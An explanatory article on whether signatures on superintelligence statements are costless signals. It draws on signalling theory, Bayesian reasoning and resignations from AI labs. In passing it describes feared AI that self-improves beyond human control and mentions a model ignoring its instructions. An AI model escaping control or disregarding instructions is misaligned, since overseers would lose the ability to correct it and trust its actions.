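# Costlier alternatives to signing statements for people who fear superintelligence

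## Why are signatures on superintelligence statements called costless?

A superintelligence statement is a short public text warning that AI could soon surpass human beings. Its signers usually want the work slowed or stopped. Campaigners have published several since 2023, and Nobel laureates, politicians, entertainers and tens of thousands of members of the public have signed them. Critics often call these signatures costless because signing requires no sacrifice, and argue that a signature therefore proves nothing about how worried the signer is. This criticism is partly right, but judging it requires knowing what the signers fear and what they agreed to when they signed.

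### What the signers fear

Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, are the most likely to do so. Much of their effort goes into frontier scaling, which means making the most capable models even more capable through more computing power, more data or better training. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors, would speed this up.

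Researchers at the labs already give parts of that job to their models. According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, a newsletter from the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the companies aim to remove people from the process entirely. Progress might then become too fast for anyone to follow and produce a system far more intelligent than any human, with no assurance that it would act in human interests.

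Some of the people who build the models share this fear. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its makers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His worry is about future systems, and he rates the risk from current models as low (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*).

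### From a pause letter to a call for prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014, published the first widely noticed statement in March 2023. The letter called for a six-month halt to developing models more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The labs continued development, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025.

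Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety circulated a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it. He had not signed the pause letter, which he said lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, but Fortune (2023) remarked that the new statement was hardly more nuanced. Its brevity probably made it easier to sign, because it committed signers to no policy and gave them little to object to.

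The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is nearly as short and far more demanding. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports going ahead. A preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to national security and human extinction. The statement doesn't specify who would impose the ban or judge whether the conditions had been met, and it doesn't oblige signers to do anything.

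More than 15,000 people signed the statement on the day of its release. The count had reached almost 65,000 by the time the Future of Life Institute published its newsletter for that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The statement's own site has since listed a total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The early signers included eight Nobel laureates and several of the best-known researchers in the field, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of those researchers' bosses did not sign. Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* noted the absence of Altman,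 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Musk, who by then ran his own lab, xAI. It also pointed out that the signers treat superintelligence as achievable, while some experts think it is unachievable or a long way off.

A more recent statement targets a single company. On 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using a reputation for safety to court investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The Future of Life Institute did not organise the statement, but its co-founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed it, and the institute publicised it the same day. The institute's *Leading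 figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) supports the accusation with the company's share filing, in which, by the institute's account, Anthropic disclosed that Claude, its AI model, writes over 90 per cent of its own code.

The odd coalition of signers included safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). It had 80 or more members at the start (The National, 2026, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*), about 430 by the evening of the next day (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and later more than 1,000. The share sale went ahead on schedule and raised more than $81 billion, the largest sum on record for a company going public. This is weak evidence about whether signatures can work, because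 a text published one day earlier had almost no time to change an investor's mind.

### The charge

The case against such lists begins with how little effort signing takes. The sign-up form for the MisAnthropic Statement requires only a name and an email address, and the organisers then send a message to confirm the signature. The whole process can take under a minute.

Signers also give up nothing. A researcher at a frontier lab can call for a prohibition on superintelligence and return to frontier scaling the same day without breaking any promise, because the text contains none. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023 and continued to run OpenAI. Defector's September 2026 essay *What If We Could Have A Future?* bluntly makes this complaint about lab staff in general. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned over the danger, but the essay says nearly all the other technologists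 who predict doom keep working at the labs, and that their "fears and consciences only ever trouble them so much."

Staying in the job is weaker evidence of insincerity than the essay implies. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. Someone who believes this can fear superintelligence and still keep the job. But someone who doesn't believe it and stays for the salary would give the same explanation, so an observer can't tell the two apart from the explanation alone.

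The critics conclude from these two premises that a signature does not show whether the signer is alarmed or following a fashion. Suppose one signer loses sleep over superintelligence and another enjoys appearing on a list with Nobel laureates. Both fill in the same two fields, so a reader of the list cannot tell them apart. This is a costless signal, a message that sincere and insincere people can send equally easily. Economists call it cheap talk and contrast it with a costly signal, an act burdensome enough that a sincere person will do it more readily than an insincere one.

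The conclusion is a little too strong, because people do decline to sign. Altman signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 but not the 2025 call for a prohibition. He may have disagreed with a ban, or signing may have risked embarrassing his company, whose stated aim was to build superintelligence. Either way, his absence is informative, and so, to a degree, are other people's signatures. They show that the signers can accept the text, but not whether they are strongly alarmed or mildly sympathetic. A government deciding whether to restrain a very large industry has reason to care about that difference.

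### A remark about a company

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher at New York University and a persistent critic of the labs, brought the phrase "cost-free" into this argument when he called an Anthropic blog post "the most incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric." In the post, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic argued that recursive self-improvement might be near. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company argued the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced models. Marcus did not believe that Anthropic wanted a pause. Outlook Business quoted him as saying, "They want people to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take". He also linked the post to the company's expected share sale.

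Marcus was criticizing a company, not individuals who sign statements, and five months later he signed the MisAnthropic Statement himself. The distinction matters because Anthropic could slow its own training runs tomorrow, though at great expense. Its decision to go on while praising the option of a pause is therefore some evidence about how much it wants one. Marcus could also have noted that in February 2026 Anthropic had removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. A mathematician at Oxford who signs a statement has no training run to stop. Her signature may still require little sacrifice, but nobody can accuse her of declining to do what she recommends. Lab employees fall somewhere in between, since none of them can halt a company but each can stop working for one.

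### The reply

Defenders of statements answer that signing is risky for some people. The Center for AI Safety introduced its 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* by noting that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest risks of advanced AI, and presented the statement's brevity as a way round that obstacle. A researcher who talked about extinction risked looking foolish to colleagues. By 2026 money had become a worry too. In its newsletter, the center claims that Anthropic's leaders built most of the network of organisations working on AI safety and are "roughly its sole funder", so people in the field hesitate to criticise the company for fear of losing grants or jobs. That fear doesn't show that anyone has lost money, and the account calls for some caution because the center led the campaign against Anthropic and gains if its signers look brave.

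An employer's displeasure is a more direct risk. When staff of the frontier labs signed a letter of their own in July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). They seem to have thought that signing openly might harm them.

So the risk of signing depends on who signs. An emeritus professor risks almost nothing by criticising Anthropic, while the head of a small safety group that hopes for a grant from Anthropic's founders may risk a good deal. Of the roughly ninety people named on the MisAnthropic site, none lists Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as a current employer. The people with the most to lose are missing, and readers cannot tell from the names alone which of the others took a risk. This is a real weakness in the first answer, because a loss that strangers cannot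 see does little to persuade them, however much it hurts the signer.

The second answer is that the critics have mistaken the statements' purpose. The organisers of both the 2023 and 2025 statements say they want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures share the concern. A belief is common knowledge when many people hold it, each knows that the others hold it, and each knows that the others know. A senator who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet because she thinks she is alone, and seeing admirals, physicists and broadcasters on a list can show her that she isn't. It helps that signing requires little sacrifice. If signing meant giving up a month's pay, many people who agree would not sign, and the list would understate how many agree.

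The Future of Life Institute released its statement together with a poll in which about 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should build superintelligence until it could be shown to be safe or controllable. The institute has a side in the debate, and the wording of a poll question can shift the result. Even so, a poll is a better guide to how many people agree than a petition that anyone may sign and most people never see. Signatures are more useful for showing who agrees, since a percentage could not have revealed that Bannon and Rice want the same law.

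Neither answer shows how much any one signer would sacrifice. Evidence of that has to come from people who did more than sign, or who signed where it could hurt them. Some have resigned from a frontier lab, refused to work on frontier models, or pledged to act if a named event occurs. Employees have signed letters that their own managers would read, and a few protesters have gone on hunger strike outside the labs' offices. These five acts require very different sacrifices, and they can be compared on two measures. Credibility is how strongly an act should raise an observer's belief that the person is sincere. Reach is how many people, and which decision-makers, hear of the act and respond to it.

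## When does a personal cost make a warning more believable?

A warning is more believable when it comes with a sacrifice that people who don't mean the warning would rarely make. A larger sacrifice adds credibility only if it deters insincere people more than sincere ones. A lab employee who resigns over the risk of extinction a week before she planned to retire has given up almost nothing, and one who leaves for a better-paid job at a rival has gained by leaving. Economists developed this reasoning in the 1970s in work on hiring.

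### Spence's job market

An employer often can't tell a good applicant from a poor one until months after hiring. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how education could solve this problem even if it taught applicants nothing useful. In his numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the weaker workers y and the stronger ones only y/2. These costs include money, time and mental strain.

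Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a level y* and 1 to everyone else. Education beyond y* or short of it brings no extra pay, so each worker chooses between y* and no education. A weaker worker chooses no education if 1 is greater than 2 − y*, or y* is greater than 1. A stronger worker studies if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1, or y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. At 1.5, a stronger worker gets 1.25 by studying and 1 by not studying, while a weaker worker would get only 0.5 by studying. If the employer requires only 0.5, everybody studies and the qualification is uninformative, and if it requires 3, nobody studies.

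Studying shows which workers have the quality an employer wants only if it is less of a burden for those workers. If it were equally burdensome for everyone, everyone would make the same choice. A higher requirement isn't always better, either. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 leaves the stronger workers worse off and gives the employer no new information, because the weaker workers were already choosing not to meet it at 1.1.

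By the same reasoning, an act that backs a warning about superintelligence separates sincere people from insincere ones if it costs more than it is worth to an insincere person and no more than it is worth to a sincere one. In Spence's market, both groups earn the same wage for their education but differ in how much it costs them. With warnings, the groups often differ in how much the act is worth to them. Suppose two researchers would each lose $500,000 in shares by resigning. The sincere one would give up $700,000 to stop contributing to a technology that she thinks may kill her children, and to be heard when she says so. The insincere one would enjoy the attention but values it at only $100,000, so only the sincere one resigns. The sorting fails if a publisher will pay $600,000 for a memoir by anyone who resigns, because then both resign. It also fails if the sincere researcher supports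 a sick parent and can't spare the money, because then neither resigns.

Fear can make some sacrifices smaller. Someone who expects the world to end within ten years loses little, by her own reckoning, when she gives up a pension that starts in thirty. Elliot Callender, a young protester, applied this logic to crossing the road. In Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), he explained that he now steps out in front of oncoming cars to save ten seconds, accepting a one in 100 million chance that one will hit him. He added that it wouldn't be worth it if he had a lot more time left. His arithmetic is right, since a one in 100 million chance of losing sixty years of life is an average loss of about 19 seconds, while the same chance of losing ten years is an average loss of about three. Sacrifices of distant rewards, such as shares that pay out years from now, therefore come close to meeting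 Spence's condition, because someone who expects a catastrophe soon gives up much less, by her own reckoning, than someone who doesn't.

### What cheap talk can still convey

A costless message can also be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. The sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the message becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs part of the proof of the theorem about bands, which still holds.

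An invented example shows how the bands arise. A researcher knows how dangerous a new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while officials consider every level equally likely. The officials want a response that matches the danger, and the researcher wants one ten points stronger. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the response it wants and the one it gets.

She can't credibly report an exact number. If officials took her figures at face value, she would add ten. If they expected this and subtracted ten, she would have a reason to add twenty. But she can credibly say whether the danger is "low", meaning below 30, or "high". Officials who hear "low" respond at 15, the middle of that band, and officials who hear "high" respond at 65. When the true danger is exactly 30, she would like a response of 40, which is halfway between the two, so she gains nothing by exaggerating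 or understating it. If she wanted only two points more than the officials did, she could credibly report five grades of danger, but if she wanted 25 points more, they would learn nothing from her.

So a signature can inform people even if the signer sacrifices nothing, depending on who signs. A retired physicist with nothing to sell wants roughly what the public wants, but officials have reason to discount the signature of an executive whose company would benefit from rules that shut out smaller rivals. Marcus made this kind of complaint about Anthropic's blog post, because he suspected that the company was thinking of its share sale.

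Most people also dislike saying things they don't believe. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik added this dislike to the model and found that senders exaggerate but still reveal part of what they know. The dislike makes sincere people slightly more willing to sign than insincere people, and it is probably the main reason a stranger's signature has any value as evidence.

### Paying now or paying later

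Political scientists borrowed the idea of costly signals to explain how governments convince rivals that they will fight. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished sinking costs from tying hands. A government sinks costs when it spends money it can't get back, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a threat so publicly that its voters will punish it for backing down. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, because voters don't punish a leader who carries out the threat, but tying hands also makes war more likely.

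A researcher who resigns and forfeits shares sends a sunk cost signal. One who publicly promises to resign if her lab starts a named project ties her hands, and she faces a penalty only if she breaks the promise. This works only if somebody would notice and penalize her, which may be less likely for an engineer watched by a few colleagues than for a president watched by voters and newspapers.

Real acts usually mix the two. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning, which makes a threat to fight easier to carry out. In his model, unlike Fearon's, bluffing is possible. A public resignation similarly mixes the two, because the person gives up their pay and would find it humiliating to return quietly to the lab.

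In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) identifies two kinds of cost that Fearon's categories leave out. A person bears instalment costs over time whatever they do, and bears reducible costs immediately but can recover some of them by following through. Quek gives the example of packing one's bags after a quarrel, which makes a threat to move out more believable because moving out has become easier.

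| Type of cost | When the person pays | Example for a lab employee |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens later | Resigning and forfeiting shares |
| Hand-tying | Later, and only after backing down | Promising publicly to resign if the lab starts a named project |
| Instalment cost | Over time, whatever happens | Moving to a worse-paid job outside the industry |
| Reducible cost | Now, but following through recovers some of it | Paying for retraining before a promised resignation |

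Ongoing sacrifices are less convincing in one respect than irreversible ones, because the person may stop making them. Someone who takes a low-paid job on principle can go back to a frontier lab two years later, and observers have to guess whether she will.

### The reasoning in numbers

Few real acts perfectly separate people who believe their own warnings from people who don't, so an observer can only estimate the probability that someone is sincere. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an act should change that estimate. The figures below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

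Suppose 1,000 lab researchers say that superintelligence may kill everyone, and an observer thinks half of them mean it. If 60 per cent of the sincere researchers and 50 per cent of the insincere ones sign a statement, there will be 300 sincere signers and 250 insincere ones. Learning that a researcher has signed then raises the probability that she is sincere from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent. If 5 per cent of the sincere researchers and 0.2 per cent of the insincere ones resign at a loss, 25 sincere researchers and one insincere one will resign. Learning that a researcher has resigned then raises the probability from 50 per cent to about 96 per cent.

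The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that someone is sincere divided by the chance that she isn't:

odds after the act = odds before × (share of sincere people who do it ÷ share of insincere people who do it)

For signing, the fraction in brackets is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2. For resigning, it is 5 ÷ 0.2, or 25. Resigning is strong evidence here, even though 19 out of 20 sincere people don't resign, because insincere people are much less likely to resign than sincere people are.

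Failing to take an easy step that many sincere people take is stronger evidence of insincerity than failing to take a hard one that hardly anybody takes. After the resignations, 475 sincere researchers and 499 insincere ones are still at work, so learning that someone has not resigned lowers the probability that she is sincere only to about 49 per cent. Learning that someone has not signed the statement lowers it to 44 per cent, because 200 sincere researchers and 250 insincere ones did not sign.

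The 96 per cent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose that investors start heavily funding start-ups founded by people who have left the big labs, and that 2.5 per cent of insincere researchers now resign, giving ethical reasons. A resignation then raises the probability that a researcher is sincere to only 67 per cent. With the original rates, an observer who initially thought that one researcher in ten was sincere would put the probability at about 74 per cent after a resignation.

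### "If they believed it, they would do more"

According to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), the San Francisco news site Mission Local sees a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Some protesters make a similar complaint. Guido Reichstadter, who fasted outside Anthropic's office, wrote, "Let us act as if this emergency is real" (*Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI*, San Francisco Standard, 2025). Reichstadter wanted people to close the gap, while sceptics cite it as proof that the fear isn't genuine.

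The sceptics argue that anyone who really believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would make great sacrifices to prevent it, and that most people who say they believe this make none. They conclude that most of these people don't believe it. The conclusion follows, and it is probably true that most of them make no such sacrifices. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put attendance at a San Francisco rally against the AI race in March 2026 at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, in a city where many people work on AI.

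The weak point is the first premise, which amounts to a claim about what share of sincere people would act. If only 5 per cent of them would resign, as in the invented example, staying in the job lowers the probability that someone is sincere from 50 per cent to 49 per cent, and the argument fails. If half would resign, staying lowers it to 33 per cent. If nine in ten would, it falls to 9 per cent and the sceptics are right. The sceptics therefore need a reason to think most sincere people in the same position would resign, and there are several reasons to think otherwise.

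A person can be certain of the danger and still stay in her job because she is equally certain that resigning would change nothing, just as a patient can refuse to pay for a useless treatment without doubting his diagnosis. This defence is weaker for someone who cares equally about all eight billion people alive. She should value a one in a million reduction in the risk of extinction at 8,000 lives, which is worth more than any salary. She can stay consistently only if she thinks that leaving would achieve even less than that, or would make matters worse because someone more careless would take her job. Most people aren't that impartial, and someone who cares mainly about her own family has little reason to give up the family's income for a one in a million reduction in risk.

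A halt also needs several labs to take part, since anyone who stops alone makes the full sacrifice and achieves little. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office, asked the company to halt development if other companies did too. Dony Christie, a community organiser, held a picnic for people in AI at a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. He told Marketplace he hoped that staff from both might meet there and "work out a deal". People who are waiting for one another may all be sincere, and can be excused for waiting, but that doesn't excuse keeping quiet about it. A researcher who would stop if others did can say so publicly with fairly little sacrifice.

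People often fail to act on beliefs they sincerely hold. Some doctors smoke, and many people who agree that a modest donation could save a child's life don't make one. Some people who fear superintelligence have changed their plans. Matthew Khoriaty told Marketplace that he had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship at an AI safety nonprofit that paid a third as much. Another guest at the picnic was reconsidering a doctorate. The picnic drew only a couple of dozen people, presumably among the most committed in the city, so it doesn't show that such choices are common. Belief also comes in degrees. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, roughly where Hubinger places it, has less reason to upend her life than someone who is sure.

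Some of the things people could do to show that they fear superintelligence are wrong, and declining to do them is no evidence of insincerity. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, Transformer reports, had written online about existential risk and allegedly went on to OpenAI's headquarters to try to break in. Transformer observes that such an attack might seem the lesser evil to a radicalised young man who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. PauseAI, a campaign group whose public chat forum he had reportedly used, condemned the attack and all other violence. People who fear extinction generally also believe that it is wrong to set fire to someone's house, so a critic who took their restraint as insincerity would have to consider an arsonist more sincere than they are.

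The argument has some force when the neglected act requires little sacrifice, is harmless and is plausibly useful, and it may have more when someone has neglected many such acts. Five omissions, each as weak a piece of evidence as not resigning, would together lower the probability of sincerity from 50 per cent to 44 if they were independent. They rarely are, because a single reason, such as a mortgage, can explain all five.

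### Betting on extinction

Sceptics also demand that pessimists bet on their forecasts. In principle, a bet is a good test of belief, because anyone who exaggerates the danger should expect to lose money. But an ordinary bet on extinction is useless, because nobody would be left to pay the pessimist if she won.

The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. But such a bet is also a loan. Doubling a sum in 13 years is interest of about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, which is less than most credit cards charge, so someone with no fear of AI might accept the same terms. The optimist is lending to a person who expects to be dead when the debt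 is due and may well spend the money. That risk tends to keep the stakes too small to prove much.

Financial markets are not much better. A pessimist could short AI companies' shares, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. But the price might keep rising until the catastrophe, and any profit after that would be useless to her. She might even buy the shares, since she expects AI to become extremely powerful. Holding Anthropic stock is therefore compatible with fearing what Anthropic builds, although it gives the holder a reason to want the company to grow. It would be more natural to stop saving for retirement, or to borrow and spend, but only someone close to certain of extinction would do that. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent would, by her own estimate, have a 90 per cent chance of being left poor in old age.

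Markets can offer some evidence of what investors as a whole expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if people widely expected either an AI catastrophe or an AI-driven boom, they would save less and long-term interest rates would rise. They took the low rates of the time as a sign that investors expected neither. This evidence doesn't help distinguish one signer of a statement from another.

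Bets on nearer events are easier to settle. A pessimist can bet money that an AI system will complete a given task by a given date, and collect if she is right. The bet shows how confident she is about the pace of AI progress, but an optimist who expects rapid progress and a good outcome would take the same side.

### Experiments on words and deeds

Bayes' rule describes what a careful observer should conclude from a sacrifice. Ordinary audiences may react differently, and researchers in several fields have studied their reactions.

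The anthropologist Joseph Henrich supplied much of the theory in 2009. He argued that people evolved to be wary of speakers who profess beliefs they don't hold, and that they look for acts a speaker would avoid unless the belief were genuine. He called these acts credibility-enhancing displays. For example, someone who says that a blue mushroom is safe becomes much more convincing after eating one. Henrich's paper offered a mathematical model, not an experiment, and according to an MIT Sloan article on later work, the idea began with the study of religious practices. The mushroom example also shows that a convincing act needn't hurt the person who performs it. Only someone who was lying would expect to fall ill from eating the mushroom, because a sincere person thinks it is safe.

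Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, tested the idea on a campaign for home solar panels in 58 American towns with 1.4 million residents. Volunteers in each town urged their neighbours to install panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8 per cent more households than those who hadn't. The volunteers chose whether to install, so the keenest may have been both more likely to do so and better at persuading people.

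To deal with that problem, Kraft-Todd and colleagues ran three preregistered, randomised survey experiments with a total of 1,805 participants. They found the same effect for solar panels and for four other unusual behaviours. It came specifically from what participants thought the volunteer believed about solar panels, as Henrich's theory implies. The result carries over to AI only in part, because a senator can't copy a researcher who resigns from a lab the way a householder can copy a neighbour who installs panels. The senator can only infer what the researcher thinks.

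Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber studied the opposite case, people whose conduct contradicts their advice. In online experiments published in 2016 and 2019, participants read about a climate researcher who urged others to save energy and whose own energy use varied between descriptions. Participants found researchers with large carbon footprints less credible and were less inclined to follow their advice. In the later paper, they were also less willing to support the policies those researchers recommended, although researchers who had since cut their footprints regained much of the lost credibility. A lab employee who warns about extinction and keeps drawing her salary may strike people much as a climate scientist who keeps flying does. But participants reacted to written descriptions and reported their own intentions, which is easier than changing how one lives or votes.

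A small cost may not make a warning more believable. In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely a Country X was to carry out a threat of war over territory. He told them that the threat's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". For sunk costs, hand-tying costs and instalment costs, the threat was no more credible at 2 than at 0, but much more credible at 10. Only reducible costs added credibility at 2. If people judge individuals the way they judge countries, which Quek did not test, asking signers of a statement to pay $20 each would shorten the list without making it more convincing.

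Earlier studies disagree about whether costs persuade people. Quek reports that in his 2016 experiment, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but doing so did not change how likely their opponents were to give way. In 2018, however, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found that sinking costs and tying hands both made threats more credible. Their results were similar for members of a political elite and the general public, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade legislators.

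### Sincerity and truth

A personal sacrifice can show that someone believes their own warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is true. Some followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping were plainly sincere but wrong when they left their jobs or spent their savings to warn people that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May 2011. Similarly, an audience that trusts a climate scientist less because she flies has learned something about her character, but her flights don't alter her measurements of the climate.

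A sincere belief is evidence about the world only if the believer would be less likely to hold it if it were false, and that takes knowledge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, and that a researcher who tests unreleased models would come to fear one 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 20 per cent if it weren't. If the observer knew she was afraid, he should raise his estimate to 25 per cent, but he can judge her fear only by what she does. At the rates of signing and resigning in the earlier example, her signature should raise his estimate to about 11 per cent and her resignation to about 23.

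No further sacrifice by her could raise his estimate above 25 per cent, because the limit depends on what she knows. If a cook in the lab's canteen was as likely to be afraid in a safe world as in a dangerous one, the cook could resign just as sincerely and the estimate would stay at 10 per cent. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was evidence that he meant his warning, and his research there was the reason to think he might be right.

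Counting resignations can also mislead. Ten resignations from one team should count for less than ten times as much as one, because colleagues see the same evidence and influence one another. Even well-informed insiders know much more about some questions than others. An engineer who has watched a model ignore its instructions has seen something that outsiders haven't, but because she hasn't seen a superintelligence, her opinion of what one would do rests on argument, which outsiders can assess for themselves.

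### Five checks on a sacrifice

The theory and the experiments suggest five questions about any costly act:

- How large was the cost, relative to what the person could afford?
- Can outsiders verify that the person paid it?
- Can the person undo the act later and recover what it cost?
- What other motives, such as a better job, publicity or a grudge, could explain it?
- How much does the person know about the danger?

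The last question bears on whether the warning is true, and the others on whether the person means it.

Khoriaty gave up roughly $130,000 a year by turning down a software job at Amazon for a fellowship. That is a large sum for almost anyone, and an outsider could confirm it by asking to see the two offers. He can partly undo the decision by applying to Amazon again. Other motives are harder to rule out, because the fellowship may be more interesting than the job and could lead to a good career in a growing field. Still, few people indifferent to the danger would take a two-thirds pay cut to work on it, so he very probably means what he says. But an offer to write software for Amazon doesn't imply inside knowledge of frontier models, so his choice should hardly change anyone's estimate of how dangerous they are.

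## What have people given up by resigning from AI labs, and what followed?

People who resign from a frontier lab give up a job they already have, whereas Khoriaty turned down an offer. Some also give up a fortune in shares. One OpenAI researcher put most of his family's wealth at risk, while others have left after their shares were secure or have gone straight to a rival.

### What a resignation can cost

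People who resign lose their salary at once, but skilled people can usually replace it. Only a few engineers have extensive experience building large AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026), and the labs compete for them. A researcher who moves to another lab may therefore lose nothing, while one who refuses to join any frontier lab accepts lower pay for as long as she stays out.

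Shares often matter more than salary. A lab typically promises a new employee shares that vest, or become her property, in portions on set dates over several years, provided she still works there. Suppose she is promised $2 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years, with nothing vesting in the first six months. If she leaves after four months, she gets none of them. Two more months of work would have earned her an eighth of the total, or $250,000. She also gives up the other $1.75 million, but she would have had to work another three and a half years for that, so it is more like future salary than savings.

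Employees normally keep their vested shares when they leave, but a contract can allow the company to cancel them. If the shares don't trade on a stock exchange, the owner may also be able to sell them only when the company arranges a sale. If the company excludes a former employee from these sales, she can't sell her shares.

Someone who resigns also loses access to unreleased models and her part in decisions about how to train them, and her knowledge soon goes out of date. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August 2026, counts the ancestry of models and how fast their training results are improving among a lab's most closely guarded information (*A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, 2026). A former employee can't see new information of this kind, and confidentiality rules usually stop her from publishing what she saw before she left, so her resignation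 may convince people that she is worried but leave her unable to show them why.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, left Google in May 2023. After a New York Times article implied that he had left to criticise the company, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Google had paid $44 million for his start-up ten years earlier. He can't have expected leaving to hurt him much financially, and there is no sign that it did.

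By Spence's reasoning, then, his resignation is weak evidence of sincerity. But it did remove a reason to discount what he said. While he worked for Google, listeners could suspect him of adjusting his warnings to suit the company. After he left, his interests were closer to the public's, and in Crawford and Sobel's model, talk alone conveys more when the speaker and listener have similar interests. Journalists and politicians have sought his opinion ever since, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to his resignation, because he was already famous and won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year.

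### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, or signed it and then broke it. The agreement barred them from ever criticising the company or disclosing that the agreement existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox. In two cases she examined, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign a long and complex set of papers.

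Because of these agreements, outsiders could learn very little from former employees' silence. People would have signed and said nothing whether they left happily or in fear.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. He wrote that the shares he stood to lose made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and The New York Times put their value at about $1.7 million.

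The day after Piper's first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should never have been in the documents and he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

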